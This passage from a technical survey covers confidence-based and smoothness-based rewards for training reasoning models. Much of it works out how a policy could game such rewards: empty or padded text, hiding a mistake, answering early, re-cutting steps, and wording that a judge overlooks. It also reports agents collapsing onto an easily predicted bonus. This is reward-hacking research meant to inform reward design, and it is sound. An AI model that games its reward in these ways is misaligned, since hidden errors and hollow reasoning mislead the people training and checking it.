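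A step earns a reward only if it raises confidence in the true answer to a new high. SWAP adds a length penalty for attempts longer than the median correct attempt in their group, and divides the penalty among the steps in proportion to $\exp(-g_k/\tau)$. Here $g_k$ is the step's own gain, $\ell_k-\ell_{k-1}$, and $\tau$ sets how unevenly the penalty is divided. Steps that add little confidence, or reduce it, receive most of the penalty.

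The pens problem shows how the two rewards score a mistake and its repair. Suppose that the policy gives the right answer, 81, a probability of 0.4 before it writes anything, and that this probability then follows the repaired attempt's earlier scores. In the table, 81 is a single token and $\tau$ is 1.

| Step | Probability of 81 | PACR's gain | SWAP's progress reward | Share of any length penalty |
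|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the multiplication | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Writes 86 | 0.3 | −0.69 | 0 | 52% |
| Corrects it to 96 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 11% |
| Subtracts 15 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% |

Adding up only the positive gains would give 1.50, nearly twice the 0.81 that a direct climb from 0.4 to 0.9 would earn. A policy could then increase its reward by making mistakes on purpose and correcting them. Both methods prevent this. SWAP rewards the correction only for the rise above the earlier high of 0.6, so the progress rewards add up to 0.81. In Dense-PACR without discounting, the gains and losses cancel, so the credit at any step depends only on the final probability and the probability just before that step. Neither method penalizes the attempt for the drop and recovery, unless SWAP's length penalty applies.

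An attempt that stays at 0.55 throughout does poorly on both. It gains 0.32 on the first step and nothing afterwards. Anchoring changes which behavior the reward favors, because writing calm, empty sentences doesn't make the true answer more likely.

The policy controls where steps begin and end, so it could raise its Sparse-PACR bonus by merging routine remarks into the sentences that make progress. SWAP makes this harder by cutting the text after a roughly fixed number of tokens and moving each cut to the next line break.

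PACR offers a theoretical argument for rewarding gains in confidence. If a model that already has the answer writes the next step, the expected gain is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. Such steps therefore raise confidence in the answer on average. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule exactly, which real language models do only roughly. It also does not show that a step that raises confidence is sound.

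In training on mathematics problems, PACR improved on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The figures are average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Outcome reward only | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 |

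These gains are uneven. For the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the 3.0 points came from the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. It gained an average of 0.4 points on the other four benchmarks. The Qwen3 model improved more broadly, gaining 8.2 points on OlympiadBench, though it lost 1.6 on MATH-500.

One version of Dense-PACR compared each step's credit with the average of the other attempts, and so could discourage below-average steps. It learned faster at first but stalled at a lower accuracy, while the version that only added credit kept improving. This is relevant to penalties for falling confidence because it suggests that punishing every weak step can stop a policy from exploring, even when the judge's confidence is about the true answer.

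SWAP applies its step rewards only to attempts that end in the right answer. On six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, it shortened the average output of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens while accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, length fell by half and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%. The baselines are the models before training, so these comparisons don't separate the effects of the progress reward, the length penalty and further training on correct answers.

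### Variance, and separate judges

Unlike the rewards described so far, *CVPO* (2026) uses the variance of a confidence trajectory. The trajectory consists of value estimates, which forecast the eventual reward at each point in the text. The method computes the variance of these estimates within an attempt, normalizes it against other attempts at the same problem, and uses it to adjust the size of the attempt's advantage. Correct and incorrect attempts have different formulas, and the one for incorrect attempts has a setting for how strongly the penalty responds to low variance. The method can therefore treat steadiness differently in right and wrong attempts, which a plain variance penalty can't do. As in the GRPO run that used EDIS, the training signal starts from a checked answer and is then reweighted.

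*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also penalizes variance in a separate judge's step scores. Its method, PROGRS, takes the scores from a process reward model that another group trained and that stays frozen while the policy learns. It divides the scores into short windows and lowers the attempt's overall process score when the scores vary within them. The paper's reason is that individual step scores do not reflect how stable the reasoning is across neighboring steps. Attempts in its benchmarks average 12 to 18 steps, so large windows would leave only a few per attempt.

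Measuring variance within windows changes what counts as unsteady. A climb of 0.05 per step has a variance of 0.0017 in each three-step window, compared with 0.030 over twelve steps. A single jump from 0.3 to 0.85 produces a variance of 0.067 if it falls inside a three-step window. If the windows don't overlap and the jump falls between two of them, it adds no variance.

PROGRS has two safeguards. The first is that every attempt also gets an outcome reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. The second addresses the fact that process reward models can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. The method *centers* the scores of the wrong attempts by subtracting their average, so scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The centered scores average zero however high the original scores were. But centering doesn't change their order, so a wrong attempt whose scores from the judge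 stay high and steady still ranks above one whose scores don't. When all attempts at a problem fail, their outcome rewards are equal and can't correct that ranking.

A reward can also use a separate judge's step scores without regard to how steady they are. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate computer programs through screenshots. Its judge scores the whole attempt and each step, and the reward is the overall score plus twice the average step score. Shuffling the step scores, or replacing them all with their average, leaves this reward unchanged. The judge replaces the usual rule-based check of success, so the reward isn't anchored to that check during training. Yet its policies succeeded more often on test tasks than policies trained with the rule-based check, by 3.3 percentage points on average (standard error 1.15). An unanchored judge can therefore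 be useful for training when the reward depends on how high its scores are.

Other papers use similar measures for different purposes. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalizes squared changes between neighboring scores, and *TDRM* (2025) measures how smooth a process reward model is. Both aim to make the judge smoother, so they don't directly reward the policy for steady scores. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) describes CRew, which uses the level of a model's confidence in its answer to pick the best of several attempts or to weight their votes. On MATH-500, CRew selected answers better than a language model grader did, partly because the grader tended to score too high.

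| Method | Judge | Statistic | Anchored | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVo | The policy's own probabilities for candidate answers | Agreement with the final answer, and the last disagreement | No | Training |
| PACR | The policy's own probability for the true answer | Number or size of gains | Yes | Training |
| SWAP | The policy's own probability for the true answer | New highs, with a length penalty | Yes | Training |
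| EDIS | The policy's own next-token probabilities | Spikes and variance of entropy | In training | Selection and training |
| CVPO | Value estimates | Variance within an attempt, as a weight | Yes | Training |
| PROGRS | A separate process reward model | Step scores, with a penalty for variance within windows | Yes | Training |
| SeekJudge | A separate judge model | Overall score plus average step score | No | Training |
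| CRew | A model's own confidence in the answer | Level | No | Selection |

No published run appears to reward low variance in a separate judge's step scores without also checking the final answer. CoVo doesn't check the final answer, but it uses the policy as its own judge. SeekJudge doesn't check it either, but it ignores variance. PROGRS penalizes variance in a separate judge's scores but also checks the final answer. In the pens example, the flat attempt earns more reward than the repaired one only if the reward doesn't depend on reaching 81, or depends on it too little to outweigh the variance penalty.

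## The mathematics of what a smoothness reward pays for

Without direct training evidence, the reward formulas are the best guide to what a policy would learn from a smoothness reward. They determine which confidence trajectories get higher rewards, but not whether a policy will find text that produces the high-reward ones.

### Trading level for steadiness

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the variance unchanged. An attempt that the judge scores at 0.1 after every step has a variance of zero, and so does one that it scores at 0.9 throughout. A designer who wants the reward to prefer the second attempt has to add the level back, for instance with

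$$R = \bar c - \lambda s$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean score, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\lambda$ sets the price of movement. In the pens problem, the repaired attempt earns $0.625 - 0.217\lambda$ and the flat attempt earns 0.55 whatever $\lambda$ is. The flat attempt wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.35. With the variance in place of the standard deviation, that threshold was 1.6. The two differ so much because squaring shrinks small numbers: a standard deviation of 0.05 is a variance of only 0.0025, so at the same $\lambda$ a penalty on the standard deviation charges far more for slight wobbles.

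If a score lies $z$ standard deviations above the attempt's mean, raising it slightly changes the reward at the rate $(1-\lambda z)/T$, which is negative when $z$ is larger than $1/\lambda$. The repaired attempt's last score, 0.9, is 1.27 standard deviations above its mean, so for any $\lambda$ above 0.79 the attempt would get a higher reward if the judge were slightly less sure of the correct answer. At $\lambda = 1$, lowering that score to 0.8 raises the reward from 0.408 to 0.413. A policy could therefore increase its reward by hedging a correct answer.

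An attempt with a score of 1 after every step still earns the maximum, so the formula doesn't penalize a policy that solves problems flawlessly. The problem arises while the policy is still learning and has to choose among imperfect attempts. It can write empty text, as in the flat attempt, or it can hide doubt. Suppose the policy writes that 12 × 8 is 86, doesn't check it, and subtracts 15 to get 71. If the judge misses the mistake and gives 0.6 at every step, this wrong attempt beats the repaired one once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.12. If the judge notices, and the scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the wrong attempt loses unless $\lambda$ is above 2.9. At $\lambda = 1$, hiding the mistake earns more on average than correcting it if the judge misses it more than 46% of the time. At $\lambda = 0$, hiding it never earns more in this example, because even an undetected mistake earns only 0.6, while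 the open correction earns 0.625.

A smoothness reward can also favor variance. The one in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) favors high variance over the whole attempt and small changes from one part to the next. Gwak and Ritter divide each attempt into 32 equal parts and average the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities in each part. They rank the attempts in a group by how much these averages vary and by how little neighboring averages differ, then multiply each attempt's two ranks to get its score. In a group of eight, a perfectly flat attempt would rank at the top for smoothness (0.94) and at the bottom for variation (0.06), so its score would be 0.06. An attempt in the middle on both would score about 0.25. Flat text therefore doesn't earn a high score, but a policy that becomes steadily less certain can score as well as one that becomes steadily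 more certain, because the score doesn't depend on the direction of change.

### How much a calibrated judge should move

A judge is *calibrated* if the probabilities it states match how often attempts end in the right answer. For example, 70% of the partial attempts it scores at 0.7 end in the right answer. On average, such a judge's next score equals its current one, because any predictable rise would already be included in the current score.

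This property ties movement to uncertainty, as Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed for any forecaster who revises a probability as evidence arrives. They measure movement by the sum of squared changes, and the uncertainty of a score $c$ by $c(1-c)$, which is largest at 0.5. For a single step, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

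$$(c_{t+1}-c_t)^2 - \big[c_t(1-c_t) - c_{t+1}(1-c_{t+1})\big] = (2c_t-1)(c_t-c_{t+1})$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the next score equals the current one on average, so the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the judge always ends at 0 or 1, no uncertainty remains, and the expected sum of squared changes is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success before the first step.

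Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both land heads, which starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

For a policy that solves a problem half the time, the expected movement is 0.25. If training raises the success rate to 0.9, the expected movement falls to 0.09, so better reasoning lowers the penalty. But the expected movement is also 0.09 at a success rate of 0.1, so on problems that the policy solves less than half the time, a penalty on squared changes alone favors solving them even less often.

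Adding the mean score helps, because a calibrated judge's mean score is $p$ on average. The expected reward becomes

$$p - \lambda p(1-p)$$

This increases with $p$ everywhere as long as $\lambda \le 1$. At $\lambda = 2$, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time earns −0.08 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by one that always fails. The same formula applies if the designer adds an outcome reward of 1 or 0 instead of the mean score.

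A policy can also lower the movement by leaving the question unresolved, since the judge then keeps some of its uncertainty. The flat attempt is the extreme case, with a score of 0.55 throughout. A calibrated judge would lower its score toward zero as the text runs out, because an attempt without an answer can't be right. A judge that stays at 0.55 may be rating whether each sentence is acceptable, as some process reward models do, instead of forecasting the result. The theorem doesn't cover such a judge, so the mathematics doesn't connect its movement to success.

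The remaining way to lower the movement is to find text on which the judge is miscalibrated. Augenblick and Rabin show that forecasters who underweight new evidence or overweight their earlier opinion move less than their fall in uncertainty requires. A policy would gain from any writing style that makes the judge do this. Training the policy can also make the judge miscalibrated. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* points out that the expected final result of a partial text depends on who continues it, so a judge fitted to an earlier policy forecasts how that policy would have finished. The damage may be limited, since in the paper's experiments scores in the middle of a text were no more sensitive to this shift than scores at the end.

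### Which attempts bear the cost

The theorem fixes only the average over many attempts. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, with the same small risk every day. A long calculation in which any mistake ruins the result works the same way. With ten steps and an even chance of getting through, the score of a successful attempt rises gradually from 0.5 to 1, and its squared changes add up to only 0.026. The score of a failed attempt drops suddenly to zero, and its squared changes add up to 0.474 on average. A smoothness reward would work well here, because the steady attempts are the ones that succeed.

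Suppose instead that the problem needs a single insight, which may come at any step. The scores of failed attempts fall gradually to 0, while those of successful attempts jump to 1 when the insight comes. The penalty is 0.026 for failures and averages 0.474 for successes. The overall average is 0.25, the same as for the earlier problem. Even with a perfectly calibrated judge, a penalty on squared changes therefore favors wrong answers on this problem and right answers on the earlier one.

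For the same reason, one very steady attempt is no evidence that the judge is miscalibrated or that the policy is gaming it. A calibrated judge that starts at 0.5 has movement above 5 in at most 5% of attempts, so an auditor can test a single attempt for too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no such test exists for too little movement in a single attempt. An auditor can test for too little movement across 200 attempts that start at 0.5, because a calibrated judge's total movement should average 50 and fall between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. Real forecasts deviate in both directions. Geopolitical forecasts by more than 3,000 people moved 20% more on average than their fall in uncertainty justified, while a program's forecasts of baseball games moved slightly too little.

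The theorem doesn't hold for total variation, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose a calibrated judge's score starts at 0.5 and moves in steps of 0.1 until it reaches 0 or 1. This takes 25 steps on average, so the squared changes add up to an average of 0.25, as the theorem requires, but the average total variation is 2.5. With steps of 0.01 it would be 25, and with a single jump to 0 or 1 it would be only 0.5. A penalty on total variation therefore encourages a policy to put all of its evidence into one step.

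### When confidence rises

A reward for rising confidence would at least reject the flat attempt. It also has a mathematical justification if the confidence is about the truth. Suppose a calibrated judge's current score is $c$ and its next score has variance $v$. The next score then averages $c + v/c$ among attempts that end right and $c - v/(1-c)$ among those that end wrong. For example, if the current score is 0.5 and the next is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, the next score averages 0.68 in successful attempts and 0.32 in failed ones.

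The economists Francetich and Kreps (2014) proved a general form of this result in *Bayesian inference does not lead you astray…on average*. They showed that if the evidence comes from the true state, the expected log-probability of that state never falls below its starting value. *PACR* applies the same mathematics to reasoning steps, with the correct answer as the true state.

The qualification "on average" matters because, in the example, one in five successful attempts drops to 0.2 at this step, and a rule that forbids any fall would penalize them all.

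The guarantee also fails when the policy writes without knowing the answer. If its probabilities are consistent, the log-probability of the true answer then falls on average. For example, if a probability of 0.5 is equally likely to move to 0.8 or 0.2, its natural logarithm falls by 0.22 on average. If the steps were drawn as if the answer were known, it would rise by 0.19 on average. This counts in favor of PACR, because a policy can't get the log-probability gains that PACR rewards by taking random steps. The paper's measurements are consistent with this. Confidence in the true answer rose in a larger share of steps in correct attempts than in incorrect ones. Among correct attempts, it rose in a larger share when GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent than when it found the logic flawed.

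None of this applies to a policy's confidence in its own answer. Suppose the policy is undecided between 81 and 71, at 0.5 each, and a step raises the probability of one of them to 0.8. Among attempts that end at 81, the average probability of 81 after this step is 0.68, and the same is true of 71 among attempts that end at 71. The average rises from 0.5 because the attempts are grouped by their final answer, and it rises whether or not that answer is right.

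Several experiments show confidence growing in this way. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions about images, asking them to reason and answer again with their earlier work still in view. From the second round on, the models were almost certain of their answers but no more accurate. In one example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 as it thought for longer, though the date was wrong. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before answering increases models' confidence, especially when they are wrong.

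Training can make this kind of confidence more informative. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train models to give calibrated confidence before and after reasoning. After this training, reasoning raised the models' confidence substantially more on questions they answered correctly than on those they got wrong.

Another approach is to measure how much the reasoning helps a second model. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes only the reasoning, and a second, frozen model uses it to produce the answer. Half of the reward is the checked result. The other half is a judge's score for the reasoning, multiplied by the rise in the second model's success rate compared with having no reasoning. If success goes from 40% to 70% and the judge's score is 0.9, the extra reward is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.135. Empty sentences that leave the success rate unchanged add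 nothing to this half of the reward, however highly the judge scores them. If the reasoning lowers the success rate, a higher score from the judge makes the penalty larger.

### Padding, early answers and step boundaries

If confidence makes one jump of size $d$, and a fraction $f$ of the scores come before it, the variance is

$$f(1-f)\,d^2$$

An attempt that scores 0.5 for five steps and 0.9 for the next five has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.040. If the policy adds 90 sentences that repeat the conclusion, and the judge scores each one 0.9, the variance falls to 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.16, or 0.0076. The padding also raises the mean from 0.70 to 0.88, so at $\lambda = 1$ the mean minus the standard deviation rises from 0.50 to 0.79.

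The sum of squared changes stays at 0.16, since the new steps add no movement. Dividing the sum by the number of steps, to be fair to longer solutions, brings back the incentive to pad. Padding can raise the variance at first. If the jump comes after eight steps out of ten, $f(1-f)$ starts at 0.16, and padding raises it to 0.25 before bringing it down.

Padding can raise the average score even with a calibrated judge, if the policy can choose when to pad. Suppose the score is 0.5 for the first five steps, then moves to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability and stays there. The policy writes 95 more steps if the score is 0.9, but only five more if it is 0.1. The mean scores for the two kinds of attempt are 0.88 and 0.30, which average 0.59, although the policy still succeeds half the time.

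GRPO can add its own incentive to pad failed attempts. The original version divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its length, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this makes the penalty per token smaller for long failures. For attempts with a positive advantage, the same division encourages brevity.

The position of a jump matters as much as its size. For a calibrated judge, the expected variance of $T$ scores is

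$$\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{k}{T}\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)\mathbb{E}\big[(c_{k+1}-c_k)^2\big]$$

If the judge's score changes once, halfway through an attempt, the variance is a quarter of the squared change. In an attempt with 100 scores, a single change right after the first score or right before the last produces a variance of about a hundredth of the squared change. A policy can therefore reduce a variance penalty by moving information to either end. It can withhold its conclusion until the final line, which keeps the earlier scores at their starting level. Stating the answer in the first line is better for the policy if that also makes the judge confident, because the whole jump then happens before the first score and the later scores can stay flat.

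An early answer can also keep CoVo's volatility low. The tests in *The Cost of Reasoning* suggest that an early answer would keep the policy's own confidence steady, even if the answer isn't stated word for word. Reasoning that clearly heads toward a conclusion has a similar, weaker effect.

The policy can also change the trajectory through punctuation. PACR's program starts a new step at a line break, or at a full stop followed by a space, and merges fragments of fewer than five tokens with the step before. "12 × 8 is 86; no, it is 96" is therefore one step. If the repaired attempt puts its mistake and correction in one step like this, the judge never scores the mistake alone, and the scores become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The variance drops from 0.047 to 0.016 and the total variation from 0.9 to 0.3. Splitting the text after a jump into 95 short lines instead of five also has the same effect on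 the variance as padding it with 90 new sentences, if each line is long enough to count as a step.

Gwak and Ritter divide each attempt into 32 equal parts, which fixes the number of readings, so line breaks don't matter. Padding can still lower the variance, because extra text pushes the jump toward one end of the attempt. But their reward favors high variance, so the policy would gain by placing the jump near the middle.

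### Six ways to flatten a confidence trajectory

Empty text, hidden doubt, an early answer, padding and re-cut steps can each make the trajectory flatter, and so can a weaker reaction from the judge. The table applies all six to the pens problem, with hypothetical scores and a reward equal to the mean minus the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Judge's scores | Reward | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
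| The original repaired attempt | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Empty text: sentences about counting carefully | 0.55 four times | 0.55 | No answer |
| Hidden doubt: writes 86, never checks, ends at 71 | 0.6 four times | 0.60 | No |
| Answer first: opens with a guess and defends it | 0.7 four times | 0.70 | Only if the guess is right |
| Padding: the repaired attempt plus 16 restatements | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, then 0.9 seventeen times | 0.70 | Yes |
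| Re-cut steps: the mistake and correction share a sentence | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Insensitive judge: the original text, weaker reactions | 0.65, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 | 0.61 | Yes |

All six get a higher reward than the original. Padding, re-cut steps and an insensitive judge leave the answer correct, so checking accuracy alone wouldn't reveal them.

Unlike the rest, an insensitive judge can produce steadier scores from exactly the same text. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge had a mean squared change from token to token of 4.27 after ordinary training and 0.23 after training that penalized such changes. Both versions ranked complete responses about equally well, with 90.3% and 90.4% accuracy. A third type of judge had a mean squared change that rounds to zero, but its accuracy was only 83.0%. The scales of the scores may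 differ, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable. Even so, someone who chose the judge with the steadiest scores would have chosen the least accurate of the three.

If the judge is frozen, a policy can still learn to use topics or styles for which the judge's confidence changes little. When one model is both policy and judge, training can change both the text it writes and how its confidence responds to that text.

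### When a tiny weight controls the whole update

Choosing a small $\lambda$ seems to limit all of these incentives. In GRPO it may not, because the algorithm divides each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose attempt $i$ earns the outcome reward $o$ minus $\lambda$ times its unsteadiness $u_i$, and every attempt in the group has the same outcome reward. The advantage is

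$$A_i = \frac{(o-\lambda u_i)-(o-\lambda\bar u)}{\lambda\,\sigma_u} = -\frac{u_i-\bar u}{\sigma_u}$$

where $\bar u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unsteadiness in the group. Both $o$ and $\lambda$ have disappeared. The table shows four attempts that all end in a wrong answer, with an outcome reward of 0 and the standard deviation of the judge's scores as the unsteadiness.

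| Unsteadiness | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Reward, λ = 0.001 | GRPO advantage, either λ | No division, λ = 0.1 | No division, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.002 | −0.00002 | 1.32 | 0.011 | 0.00011 |
| 0.10 | −0.010 | −0.00010 | 0.36 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| 0.15 | −0.015 | −0.00015 | −0.24 | −0.002 | −0.00002 |
| 0.25 | −0.025 | −0.00025 | −1.44 | −0.012 | −0.00012 |

GRPO pushes hard toward the steadiest wrong attempt, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or a hundred times smaller. Programs usually add a small constant, such as 0.000001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In this example, that constant would halve the advantages only if $\lambda$ fell to about 0.00001.

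If the least steady of the four had been right, its outcome reward of 1 would have outweighed the differences in steadiness. At $\lambda = 0.1$ its advantage would be 1.73, and the other three would have advantages between −0.56 and −0.59. The weight therefore limits the effect of the smoothness reward as intended only when results differ, and they often don't. A policy that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all eight attempts in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 90% of the time succeeds in all eight equally often.

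Small groups and noisy scores make the magnification worse. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two attempts per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The advantages are therefore 1 and −1, however close the rewards were. The division may also magnify differences that are only noise in the judge's scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved quality and variety when a learned model supplied noisy rewards, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) likewise reports that training is more stable without the division when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

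Gwak and Ritter identified the cancellation in their own reward. For attempts that agree with the majority, they add their combined score for variation and smoothness to TTRL's majority reward. The addition changes a reward by at most 0.05, compared with a gap of 2 between agreeing and disagreeing attempts. But when all attempts agree, the addition determines the whole advantage, even if the shared answer is wrong.

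A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for two passes over 30 competition problems averaged 25.5% accuracy across four benchmarks with plain TTRL, 26.0% when random numbers replaced the combined score, and 27.6% with the real score. The 95% interval for the real score's advantage over random numbers included zero, so the trajectories' shape may have contributed little. The run was also too short to show whether the policy would eventually game the score.

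When every answer in a group is right, the smoothness term favors some correct solutions over others. Gwak and Ritter had another model, GPT-6 Luna, rate the reasoning in such solutions. Those with the highest combined score were rated worse than randomly chosen correct ones more often than better, by 7.7 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for a larger one. But when they fine-tuned the smaller model on verified solutions, weighting those with a high combined score more heavily raised average accuracy by 1.9 points over equal weights. So the score carried some useful information once wrong answers had been removed.

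The clearest test of the cancellation used a different extra reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation and gave them a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Over a whole attempt, the bonus could change the total reward by at most $\lambda$, while success added 10. Wang tried $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend. They could be larger than the values in the table because the program compared up to 200 individual steps at a time instead of four whole attempts.

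All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less, against 49.5% without the bonus. The agents had learned to stay where their observations were easy to predict. When Wang replaced the bonus with random rewards of the same spread, which the agents couldn't influence, success fell only to 23.4%. Magnified noise was therefore harmful, but the complete collapse required a signal that the policy could control. The steadiness of a judge's scores is such a signal if the policy's writing can affect it.

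Wang states that $\lambda$ cancels only if the extra reward accounts for most of the differences within the group. A length penalty or a reward for correct formatting could also vary between attempts, and $\lambda$ would then matter again. The pressure also fades once all attempts are equally predictable, or equally steady. In Wang's runs, this happened too late to prevent the collapse, and removing the division afterward brought no recovery.

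*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) distinguishes the three methods by what they do with the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. A smoothness term can stop DAPO from discarding a group of four wrong attempts, because their rewards are no longer identical. To discard such groups, the program would have to check the outcome rewards alone. Wang tested a filter that dropped every group in which all attempts had failed, and success recovered to 39.6%.

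*GDPO* (2026) describes another variant, which normalizes the rewards separately before adding them. If the designer applies $\lambda$ after normalizing, $\lambda$ no longer cancels, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the steadiest attempt in the table gets 0.13 instead of 1.32. But trivial differences in steadiness then count as much as large ones in every group, including those with mixed results. Two of Wang's runs with this kind of normalization avoided collapse and reached 31.2% and 42.2%, both below their baselines.

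Leaving out the division worked best, with a success rate of 51.6%. The same algorithm without the prediction bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus was no longer harmful but had no measurable benefit.

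## Changes of wording that move a judge's score, or keep it still

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model misjudge it. Most published attacks on judges change the wording of an answer to raise its score without improving the reasoning. But a policy trained with a smoothness reward only has to stop the score from falling when it makes an error.

In the pens problem, rewarding steadiness reduces how much the wording has to raise the judge's scores for a wrong attempt to win. The attempt that never corrects 86 gets scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 from a judge that notices the error. If the reward is the mean score alone, the policy needs wording that lifts the last three scores above 0.63 to beat the repaired attempt, so the judge would have to become more confident at the error. If the reward is the mean minus the standard deviation, wording that keeps those three scores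 at 0.44 is enough, even though the judge still becomes less confident at the error.

A judge that overlooks errors therefore helps a policy that wants steady scores, even if nobody can push its scores up.

### Errors that barely lower the score

In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues published tests of how altering a solution changes its score from two process reward models. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step. The researchers took solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked where the errors are, and had GPT-4o produce thousands of altered versions. GPT-4o also checked the alterations, and the researchers inspected the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

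Four kinds of edit leave the reasoning intact, so the score should not change. The other four break the reasoning or its link to the question. The table gives the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Alteration | Qwen judge | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
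| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Inserted false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| A different question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| No question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Ordinary rewording hardly changes either judge's score. This is reassuring about accidental changes, but less so about training, because a policy can try many wordings and keep the one that gets the highest reward.

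The inserted assumptions are closer to what a smoothness reward would encourage. Many of the Qwen judge's scores fell by the full 1, but a substantial number barely moved. If every change had been either −1 or 0, the mean change of −0.78 would imply that 22% of the corrupted solutions kept their original scores.

Skywork-7B's small drop is harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step, so the score may have dipped at the false assumption and recovered by the end. A smoothness reward would penalize such a dip. The published averages don't show how often the score stayed level throughout.

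The paper also contradicts itself about solutions paired with a different question. According to the main text and a figure, Skywork-7B reliably penalizes them, with most score changes near −0.8, while the Qwen judge keeps its scores high. In the summary table, however, the Qwen judge's scores change more. These accounts can't both be right, because with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of Skywork's changes could be −0.8 or lower. A figure caption also says the Qwen judge misses false assumptions, even though its average drop is 0.78. Each judge clearly has blind spots, but it is less certain which blind spots belong to which judge.

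In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (February 2025), Xu, Dong and colleagues tested whether judges' scores depend on the question at all. Their judges were two Skywork process reward models and two RLHFlow models, one that scores steps and one that scores only the whole solution. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing half the steps did. Changing the numbers in the question had a much larger effect, especially on GSM8K. They concluded that the scores mostly reflect whether a text is consistent with itself and with any question shown beside it.

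They also had the judges pick the best of several attempts. The figures are average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy and judge | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 16 attempts, Skywork-1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 8 attempts, RLHFlow whole-solution judge | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
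| Llama-3.2-1B, 8 attempts, RLHFlow step judge | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The Qwen policy isn't a sensitive test of whether the judges use the question, because selection gained only 2.1 points even when they saw it. With the Llama policy, removing the question reduced the gain by about a quarter, so the judges did use it but didn't need it for most of the gain.

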